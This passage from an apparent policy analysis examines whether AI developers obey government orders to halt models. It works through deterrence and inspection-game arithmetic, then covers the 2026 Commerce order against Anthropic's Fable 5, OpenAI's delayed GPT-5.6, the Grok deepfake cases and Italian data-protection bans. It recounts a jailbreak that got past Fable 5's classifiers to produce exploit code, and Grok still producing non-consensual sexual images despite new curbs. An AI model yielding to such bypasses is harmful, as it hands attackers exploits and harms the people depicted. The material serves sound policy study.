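An order can damage a company's reputation even if the company obeys. Anthropic's prospectus says that measures like the June export restrictions could cause "significant reputational harm" however they end. According to Nolan, it also warns that the dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. A company that cares about its reputation therefore has a reason to obey an order that has become public, but also a reason to keep an incident quiet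 so that no order comes.

### Hiding an incident and defying an order

A company that defies a public stop order is almost certain to be caught. DHS knows what it ordered, and an official with an account can send the model a question and see whether it answers. The company's decision whether to comply therefore depends almost entirely on whether the penalties exceed the gain from defying the order.

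The calculation is different for hiding an incident, because the agency may never learn that it happened. Suppose a model earns $20 million a day and the company's staff discover a covered incident that no outsider knows about. They expect that reporting it would lead to a 30-day shutdown and cost $600 million in revenue. If they say nothing and DHS finds out a year later, the maximum fine for the late report is $2 million a day for 350 days, or $700 million. The shutdown would still follow, bringing the total to $1.3 billion. A company that weighed only these sums would stay silent unless it put the chance of discovery above 46%.

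Early discovery would make the penalty smaller. If DHS learned of the incident 30 days after the staff did, the report would be only 15 days late and the fine at most $30 million. Reporting would then be cheaper only if the chance of discovery were above 95%. The incentive to report also depends heavily on what companies expect to happen afterward. If reports usually led to a few questions and an agreed repair, a company would save little by hiding an incident, and even a modest chance of discovery would make it report.

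The chance that an incident will be discovered depends partly on who else was affected. A victim outside the company can raise the alarm, as Hugging Face did in July, while an incident confined to the developer's own computers may be known only to a few employees. If companies respond to these incentives, they will tend to disclose incidents that outsiders would have discovered anyway.

A company could also end customers' access, confirm the shutdown to DHS and secretly keep using the model for its own research. Outsiders could not detect this by sending questions, so p would again be low. The company would also keep much of the model's value, because developers now rely on their own products. According to Nolan, Anthropic states in its prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research. The bill's requirement that DHS verify each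 confirmed shutdown matters most in this situation, if the inspection covers internal systems as well as the public service.

### Why occasional inspection leaves some violations

So far we have treated p as fixed, but the agency partly controls it by deciding how often to inspect. Game theorists study this as an inspection game, which they developed in the 1960s to analyse arms control agreements. The agency decides whether to inspect and the company decides whether to comply, and neither knows the other's choice in advance.

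In the invented example below, a violation gains the company $10 million. If the agency inspects, it always finds the violation, prevents $20 million of harm to the public and fines the company $50 million. Each inspection costs the agency $1 million. The agency does not count the fine as its own income.

| | Company complies | Company violates |
|---|---|---|
| Agency inspects | Company: 0; agency: −$1 million | Company: −$40 million; agency: −$1 million |
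| Agency does not inspect | Company: 0; agency: 0 | Company: +$10 million; agency: −$20 million |

Neither side can settle on one choice. If the agency always inspected, the company would always comply, and the agency would be wasting $1 million each time. If the agency then stopped inspecting, the company would start to violate, and inspection would become worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side acts unpredictably at a rate that gives the other no reason to change:

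- The agency inspects 20% of the time. At that rate the company's expected fine is 20% of $50 million, exactly the $10 million it would gain.
- The company violates 5% of the time. At that rate the harm that an inspection can be expected to prevent is 5% of $20 million, exactly the $1 million that the inspection costs.

The violation rate in this game depends on the cost of inspection and the harm it prevents. If inspections needed scarce specialists and cost $5 million each, the company would violate 25% of the time. By contrast, doubling the fine to $100 million would leave the violation rate at 5%, because the agency could inspect half as often and still deter the company equally well. The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this result in a 1989 paper arguing that heavier penalties might not reduce crime.

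Inspectors also miss violations. If an inspection finds only half of them, the agency has to inspect 40% of the time to keep the company indifferent between complying and violating, and the violation rate rises to 10%. If inspections find less than 20% of violations, even constant inspection would not deter the company, because its expected fine would be less than $10 million. Detection rates this low are a real possibility with AI, because inspectors may not know what a dangerous internal system looks like or which of a company's many systems to examine.

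Tsebelis's result depends on the agency deciding each time whether an inspection is worth the money. If a law committed the agency to inspecting 25% of the time regardless of what it expected to find, a company that knew this would always comply, because the expected fine for violating would be $12.5 million. A higher fine would also help under such a law, because the agency could commit to fewer inspections. For this reason, the FRONTIER Act's six-monthly assessments by outside verifiers may deter more than the AI Kill Switch Act's subpoenas, which DHS could use as often or as rarely as it liked.

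### What stopping costs a company that has rivals

A developer that stops also risks falling behind its competitors. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic told investors its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. The article also cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by about four months. A company that had to halt development for 90 days might lose most of a four-month lead. An order that only ended customers' access would cost the company revenue but let its researchers keep working.

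Competing AI developers can face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers both prefer both pausing to both racing. If one pauses, the other gains by continuing and taking its customers. If one continues, the other loses customers unless it continues too. Each therefore continues whatever the other does, and both end up with the outcome they like less.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will not slow down on its own and will lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to automate its research. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. This evidence only concerns what the company would do by choice. A company that would never stop on its own might still obey an order, because defying one carries penalties that continuing to compete without one does not.

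A stop order solves the dilemma only if it binds competitors too. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would apply to the company whose system caused the incident, and its rivals could keep selling. Developers therefore have reason to support general rules and resist orders aimed at them alone. A general rule would also leave a gap if it did not cover foreign developers. After the June order, Fortune (2026) suggested that foreign customers might gradually switch to alternatives developed in their own countries.

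Competition could also help the agency. A rival that suspects a violation has an incentive to report it, which raises p. A company that fears losing a product to an order may also take more care before releasing it. Fortune thought that OpenAI might now hesitate to launch its next model because a similar order could cost it billions in revenue. The same fear could also make a company more secretive about its model's faults.

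### Obeying rules that seem legitimate

Many researchers who study compliance think the deterrence condition leaves out an important motive. People and companies often obey rules because they accept the authority behind them, even when they would probably gain by disobeying. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler reported interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents, 804 of whom he interviewed again a year later. Those who regarded the police and courts as legitimate said they obeyed everyday laws more often, and this view of legitimacy predicted their reported behaviour better than their estimate of the risk of being caught. Their view of the authorities depended heavily on whether they thought the procedures were fair.

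Chicago residents were describing offences such as speeding and littering, which are very different from a decision worth billions of dollars. Evidence about businesses is somewhat more relevant. In a 2001 study of Danish farmers and environmental rules, Søren Winter and Peter May found that a sense of duty and social pressure influenced compliance about as much as calculation did. Knowing the rules also mattered a great deal.

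Pollution control offers another reason to doubt the simple calculation. The economist Winston Harrington noted in 1988 that American regulators inspected factories infrequently and rarely imposed fines, yet firms seemed to comply most of the time. In his model, which does not rely on legitimacy, regulators watch firms with bad records more closely, so a firm complies partly to avoid becoming a target. Karine Nyborg and Kjetil Telle later questioned whether this compliance was puzzling. They found in Norwegian data that minor violations were common but that firms faced a credible threat of punishment for serious ones.

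If legitimacy does influence developers, the procedure for issuing an order affects whether they obey it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, offers no hearing before an order and treats the Secretary's silence on a petition as a refusal. Both rules reduce delay, but a company could reasonably find them unfair. The bill does require DHS to send Congress a report on every order, including the determination behind it, which gives officials some reason to explain themselves. The FRONTIER Act would go further by giving developers a hearing on request and sending Congress each order, along with a report every six months on how the Secretary was using the power, according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026).

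Fair procedure and heavy penalties can work together. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should normally begin with persuasion and move to harsher measures only when a company does not cooperate. A company that expects fair treatment has reason to cooperate early, and the threat of a shutdown discourages it from exploiting a patient regulator. This works less well in an emergency, when officials may have no time to try persuasion first.

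### Questions that theory leaves open

Self-interest and acceptance of the government's authority can each explain why Anthropic obeyed the June order while disagreeing with it. Export law carries criminal penalties, so a company that cared only about money and keeping its executives out of prison would have complied. A company that accepted the government's authority to issue the order would also have complied, even if it thought the order was mistaken. A more informative test would be an order that cost more to obey than any likely penalty, or one that a company could probably violate without being detected.

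The most important quantities are also unknown. Nobody outside a developer knows how much its executives value a three-month lead, and the executives may not have a firm figure themselves. The chance that an agency would discover a hidden incident is even harder to estimate, because nobody can count the incidents that remain hidden. The deterrence calculation also assumes that the company can pay. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry, Nolan reports. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so the threat of paying compensation won't make it take full account of harm on that scale.

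The people in charge may not be trying to maximise profit. At Anthropic, the seven co-founders jointly direct a share with 50.1% of the votes on key corporate matters, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. They could accept a loss that ordinary shareholders would reject. If they believed a model was dangerous, they would probably want to stop it before any agency asked. But founders who believed humanity would be safer if their company stayed ahead might see a stop order as dangerous, and the fines in either House bill would then matter little to them.

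## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic is the nearest thing to a natural experiment (a case where events change one condition and leave most others alone) on whether a developer will stop. On one Friday, the administration first pressed the company to withdraw two models, then legally barred it from giving foreigners access to them. The models stayed online after the request and went offline within five hours of the order. The two sides disagree about much of what passed between them, so the value of the comparison depends on which of the disputed facts are true.

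### The models and the weakness

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations doing defensive security work under its Project Glasswing programme. Fable 5 was for the general public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one of Fable 5's main safeguards, a set of smaller AI systems called classifiers that check each exchange and block dangerous requests. The company set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous.

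A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times that the release was coming and heard no objection (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic goes further, claiming that officials explicitly approved the deployment (Axios' *They screwed us*, 2026).

Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak, which is a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday 11 June.

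Anthropic maintained that the finding was minor. It later tested eight other models, including older and weaker ones of its own, and reported that all of them could produce the exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. She got the document from Anthropic but said the company was not paying her, according to an extract from The Atlantic that Willison reproduced. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, although Moussouris was the only outside expert known to have read the findings.

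David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly the White House's lead official on AI, replied that a bypass giving access to a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. A reasonable argument for his view is that, even if weaker models can find the same flaws, the technique might also have worked on harder ones. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Mowshowitz, who thought the government's case was baseless, proposed testing whether the technique lets a Fable user exploit a software flaw that only Mythos had been able to exploit. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. It also says the Commerce Department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so outsiders could not compare the two sides' evidence.

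### What happened before the letter arrived

The sequence of events on Friday 12 June shows what Anthropic did while it was still free to refuse. All times are Eastern.

- **Morning:** Officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model, according to an administration official who spoke to Axios.
- **1 pm:** The government called and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source. The source said that officials cited a national security threat and gave no further details.
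- **2:30 pm:** The deadline in the Anthropic source's account ran out, with both models still online.
- **5:21 pm:** Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.
- **About 10 pm:** Users lost access.

Sacks gave the administration's version in a post the next day, writing that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined (Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026)). Sacks presented this as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is second-hand. An unnamed senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us". After Politico published *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026),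 a person close to Anthropic disputed that the company had ever had a choice.

The attempt at persuasion must have been shorter than some reports suggest. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which draws on Politico, puts it at around 24 hours. But Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and the letter arrived late on Friday afternoon, so 24 hours would cover nearly the whole episode, including officials' discussions among themselves. The South Korean outlet Digital Today, relaying the same Politico report, says Amodei took the government's call after about an hour and a quarter and that three calls followed.

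The accounts agree that officials demanded a withdrawal before they imposed any legal duty, that Amodei argued the weakness was narrow, and that both models were still running when the letter came. It is less clear whether Amodei flatly refused or disputed the evidence until time ran out, whether a repair would have satisfied the officials, and how openly they threatened him. According to Axios' Anthropic source, Amodei spoke with the administration after it had told the company that export controls were coming. If so, the request was already close to an ultimatum, though it had no legal force.

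Anthropic's two posts about the episode do not mention an earlier request. On 18 June, four members of the House, including Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, sent Lutnick a letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published. They asked whether anyone had asked Anthropic to pause voluntarily and, if so, how long before the order. They also asked whether the company had received the factual basis for the concern and a chance to fix the problem.

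Despite these gaps, the comparison is informative because the company, the models and the alleged weakness were the same before and after 5:21 pm. The main change was that continuing became a possible crime. The letter also proved that the government was serious, and Anthropic had had several more hours to prepare a shutdown affecting hundreds of millions of people. A company that needed more than 90 minutes to decide could look as if it had refused. But Anthropic wrote that night that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model, so it probably would not have withdrawn Fable 5 on the evidence it had seen.

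Anthropic had handled a smaller request differently. Some weeks earlier the government had asked it to end a telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it did so quickly. That request affected one customer of a restricted programme, so agreeing did little harm to Anthropic's business. Both responses fit a company that complies only when it has little to lose, but two requests are too few to establish a pattern.

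### How a trade law became a stop order

Lutnick's letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's main authority for controlling exports of civilian products that also have military uses. BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Act. These let BIS require a single company to get a licence for a particular kind of export by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a new rule.

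Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually to named customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), but the letter to Anthropic covered every destination and every foreign person. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). This helps explain how the government could go from a phone call to a binding order in about a day.

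The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States through the "deemed exports" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to them as an export to their home country. The rule exempts citizens and permanent residents but covers people on work visas, including many of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could apply for individual licences, and the licence requirement would last until BIS revised or withdrew it.

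Lutnick seems to have intended a general shutdown, although, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out, he did not formally order one. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report, based on people familiar with a call that evening, in which Amodei said the company could not offer the model under these terms and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." By switching the models off for Americans too, Anthropic apparently did what the government wanted, even though the letter required less.

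The Act makes a wilful violation of the order a crime, with a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison for an individual and a $1 million fine, and it also allows civil penalties. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* cites a Bloomberg report that Lutnick's letter warned of criminal charges. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such penalties, so Anthropic's obedience in June is imperfect evidence of how a developer would respond to an order under that bill.

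### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When someone abroad uses Fable 5, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answers leave the country. Lawyers disagreed about whether this counts as an export. If it does not, Commerce had no power to stop most of the use that its order blocked.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the government's authority plausible. He thought the weights fitted the export rules best, because they are the technology itself, but a control on weights alone would affect only employees who handle them. He also saw an argument for treating some of a model's answers as exports, because the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. A third argument is that giving foreigners access to a model amounts to handing over some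 of the technology, because a rival could ask it a very large number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation.

The case against is at least as strong. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The essay answers the distillation argument by comparing a model with ordinary software. Programmers write readable source code and convert it into object code, which computers run. Engineers can sometimes reverse this conversion, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude object code. Laboriously copying a model through its answers looks similar. As for treating answers as exports, Lutnick's letter named the two models but no particular kind of answer.

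BIS itself had also taken the opposite position. Companies widely read its advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 as placing remote use of cloud software outside export controls, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power.

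The order's breadth raised a separate problem. Lutnick cited one provision on emerging technologies essential to national security and another on the risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for that concern, but they found no precedent for using it to restrict every foreign person.

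No court settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, a customer with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

Anthropic obeyed an order that it had reasonable grounds to challenge. It could have read the letter narrowly, kept the weights in the United States and continued to answer questions from abroad. Mowshowitz thought the company would probably win if a judge ever ruled on the merits. But he thought it would be reckless to ignore the letter, and that even a lawsuit would mostly end the chance of a political settlement. The government had other ways to hurt Anthropic, which was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. Anthropic may have obeyed as much because of that wider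 pressure as out of respect for export law.

### How the controls came off

At first it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to get its models back. On the night of the order, an administration official said the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security systems (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). Sacks wrote the next day that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials were insisting on safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can currently build. Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but two days later the talks had stalled.

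The government lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff, but kept the right to change the list at any time (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

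By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, but also stops more harmless coding work. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, the case for an emergency halt looks weaker. However, this account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in presenting it favourably.

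In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick listed three commitments from Anthropic, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026):

- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models
- to inform the government of malicious activity.

Anthropic gave more detail in its own announcement, promising government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The stop order thus led to promises of more monitoring, which a government that wants to watch a developer may value more than the 18-day shutdown itself.

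Those promises are no longer purely voluntary, because Lutnick reserved the right to consider reimposing the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's lawyers, who had represented Legion, note that he set no criteria for reimposing it and that the exact terms of the commitments remain undisclosed. Anthropic may face another order if it shares less than officials expect, but without the text, outsiders cannot judge whether it has kept its word. Kessler extended the point to other developers, telling the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal".

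### How far the result carries over to other orders

Anthropic cut off a service with hundreds of millions of users less than five hours after receiving the letter. Even the security teams in Project Glasswing lost access to Mythos 5. A large developer can therefore stop a hosted model quickly, at least when the model does not resist and the developer controls the servers. The speed is also evidence that a company would not routinely keep a profitable product running while its lawyers argued.

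But this order was relatively cheap to obey, because Anthropic could keep selling its other models. The company also expected a short interruption. On 18 June its head of international business told reporters in Seoul that he was very confident the models would return within days. Anthropic had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to list its shares, so an open fight over criminal penalties could have cost it far more than two and a half weeks of lost sales. A company would have less financial reason to obey an order that halted all its models, or halted one indefinitely.

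Compliance was also easy to see from outside the company, but activity inside was harder to observe. The order barred foreign employees from using the models, while staff who were American citizens or permanent residents could lawfully keep using them for research. Outsiders could not check whether Anthropic kept its foreign employees from using the models. The order did not require Anthropic to stop training new models, so the episode does not show whether a developer would give up a system it was using to build the next one.

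Anthropic may also be unusual. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks. Refusing the first such order would have made him look insincere. A developer that had always opposed this power might have obeyed for fear of the same penalties, or it might have gone to court that weekend.

The government also learned of the weakness from Amazon, whose researchers could test Fable 5 because Anthropic had released it. A model still in internal use would not have had that outside scrutiny.

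## Other orders and requests to halt AI systems

Less than two weeks after Anthropic's models went offline, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to hold back its unreleased model GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed, though no law required it to. Authorities in California, Europe and Asia have also told developers to halt AI systems, and some developers complied within about a day while others openly refused. Comparing these cases helps to distinguish what was specific to Anthropic from what generally makes companies obey.

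### OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-5.6

According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, a reference to Anthropic's restricted model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a smaller danger. In the company's tests on two web browsers, the model found bugs but did not build a complete working attack on its own.

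On 26 June OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each company, whereas OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reported that OpenAI sent officials a list and received feedback. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected officials to approve customers one by one or limit the first group to about 20.

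CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The company released the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A source told Mills that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying "no such permission is required or granted" and citing an executive order of 2 June that rules out mandatory licensing of AI models.

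Observers disagree about how free OpenAI was to refuse. According to Fortune (2026), the company described its own case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the June order implicitly threatened every other developer, making OpenAI's agreement voluntary in name only. The timing supports this, as does OpenAI's acceptance of terms it had not expected and openly disliked. But Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models.

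OpenAI said a short delay was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", meaning that it expected to get the model to market sooner by cooperating than by refusing. A company can reach that conclusion without being threatened, but it still has to consider what officials could do if it refused, and OpenAI had just seen what they did to Anthropic.

Anthropic had kept its models online when officials first asked it to withdraw them, but officials asked much less of OpenAI, so the difference in their responses does not show that OpenAI is more obedient. OpenAI only had to postpone a launch by about two weeks, and no customer lost anything they already had. The request also seems to have covered only outside customers, so OpenAI's staff could presumably keep using the model.

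### Demands over Grok's sexualised images

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, develops the chatbot Grok, which people can use through an app, a website and Musk's social network X. In late December 2025 X began letting users edit posted photographs with Grok, and many of them used it to undress real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) cites these figures.

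Indonesia and Malaysia restricted access to Grok on 10 and 11 January without waiting for xAI, Fortune (2026) reported. The Philippines also blocked it. All three countries began restoring access within weeks, after X agreed to add safety measures, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). A national block needs no cooperation from the developer, and these blocks gave X a reason to negotiate.

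California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January. He demanded that the company stop creating or helping to create such images, citing state civil and criminal law, and asked it to confirm within five days what steps it was taking (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026)). A cease-and-desist letter carries no penalty itself. The laws Bonta cited already bound xAI, but he would have had to go to court to enforce them.

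xAI did change Grok, in several steps. Around 9 January it limited image generation to paying users. On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop Grok's account on the network from editing real people into revealing clothing. The company says it had stricter safeguards in place worldwide by 20 January. But in tests that nine Reuters reporters ran between 14 and 16 January, Grok met 45 of 55 requests for such images, according to the Ukrainian outlet dev.ua. Those tests took place while xAI was still making changes, so they mostly show that X had announced a solution before it had one. More telling is that on 3 February Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) still found the chatbot producing them. Grok's public account had stopped posting such images in the same volume, as Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized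 images* noted.

The clearest test of the company's assurances came in the Netherlands. Offlimits, an organisation that fights online sexual abuse, wrote to xAI and X on 4 February and sued after initially getting no reply. On 6 March the companies' lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok still allowed sexualised images of real people. Three days later Offlimits used Grok to make a video that undressed a man from a photograph, and Grok did not check whether he had consented. The judge also noted that the companies claimed to have made it impossible to generate child abuse images while arguing that nobody could technically guarantee full compliance.

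On 26 March the court ordered xAI and X to stop generating and distributing sexual images that undress Dutch residents without their consent, and to stop producing child abuse images in the Netherlands. It also barred X from offering Grok while users could still exploit it in this way. The penalty was €100,000 a day, capped at €10 million, and the companies had to tell Offlimits in writing how they had complied (Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*). The €100,000 applies to each defendant, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*. If the cap does too, a company that ignored the ruling would reach it after 100 days and then owe nothing more unless Offlimits went back to court. It is not publicly clear whether the companies have paid any penalty.

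Offlimits had sued because it thought regulators were moving too slowly, and the British case supports that view. Ofcom, the UK media regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. On 3 February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) shows that by 14 October the regulator had narrowed the case but still made no findings. Ofcom could ask a court to make internet providers block the site. It could also fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but only after a long procedure. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, and in December *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) still treated the case as a test of whether Europe would enforce its existing rules.

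Ofcom got some results without an order. Its investigators found that accounts with no age check could sometimes reach pornography on X, and X fixed this after Ofcom raised it. By October xAI had barred British users of its separate Grok chatbot from generating pornographic content, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. Ofcom also depended less on the company's word than California did. It can fine firms that answer its information requests inaccurately or late, and it announced an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok from their own accounts and devices.

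Checking whether a model has lost one ability is much harder than checking whether it is switched off. To find out whether Grok can still undress people in images, testers have to try many wordings on every version of the product, and one successful attempt does not prove that the developer acted in bad faith. The graduated measures in the AI Kill Switch Act would be hard to verify for the same reason, so a developer could more easily make a false claim that it had disabled one capability than that it had shut a model down.

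### Two Italian orders, two answers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets national authorities restrict or ban the processing of personal data. Such a ban can effectively stop a chatbot from operating, because it needs to process what users type. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used this power against an American developer in 2023 and a Chinese one in 2025.

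On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data immediately. It said the company had no legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI denied breaking the law but blocked users in Italy within about a day of the order's publication. The Garante then set conditions, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of one's data in training. Italy had therefore suspended general access to a model within its borders three years before the June 2026 order, which *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the first government intervention to do so.

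OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in about a day. Anyone there could confirm the block by trying to open ChatGPT, although people using software to disguise their location could still get in. The order also covered all processing of Italians' data. Compliance with that part was harder for anyone outside OpenAI to check, as the model had already learned from text about Italians and kept running for the rest of the world. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine, partly because it found that OpenAI had not notified it of a data breach in March 2023. OpenAI said it would appeal.

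On 28 January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the two companies behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek what personal data they collected and where they stored it. The next day, DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the reply completely insufficient, and on 30 January it ordered them to stop processing Italians' data immediately. People in Italy could still open DeepSeek's website in the following days.

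DeepSeek's response in South Korea two weeks later shows that a Chinese developer will sometimes comply with a foreign regulator. It appointed a local representative and admitted that it had given too little attention to Korean privacy law. When the country's privacy commission recommended a pause, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app on 15 February and resumed them in late April. The commission's recommendation had less legal force than the Italian order. It was also less disruptive to follow, because existing users and visitors to the website kept their access.

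In Germany, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to withdraw its app voluntarily or make its data transfers lawful. When DeepSeek did neither, the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. A regulator that cannot make a developer comply may still be able to act through companies that distribute the developer's product.

### California and the self-driving cars

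Disputes over self-driving cars show how software companies respond to an authority that can take away a permit, although the cars are not general-purpose AI. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) registers cars and issues permits for companies to test self-driving ones on public roads.

On 14 December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a testing permit. California's DMV told it the same day to stop until it had one. Uber refused, arguing that its cars needed a person behind the wheel to monitor them and so did not count as autonomous under the state's definition. Two days later it said publicly that it would continue, and the attorney general's office threatened to go to court. On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 test cars, and Uber stopped that day. It then moved the cars to Arizona, where the governor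 had welcomed it.

The permit cost $150 and about 20 companies already had one, so the fee does not explain Uber's refusal. But permit holders had to report crashes and any time a human had to take over, and the state published those reports. Uber may have wanted to avoid that scrutiny, or to establish that the rules did not apply to it. On the first day, one of its cars had run a red light. Uber blamed the human driver, but in February 2017 the New York Times reported that internal documents indicated the self-driving system had failed to recognise the light. Uber got its permit that March and returned to California.

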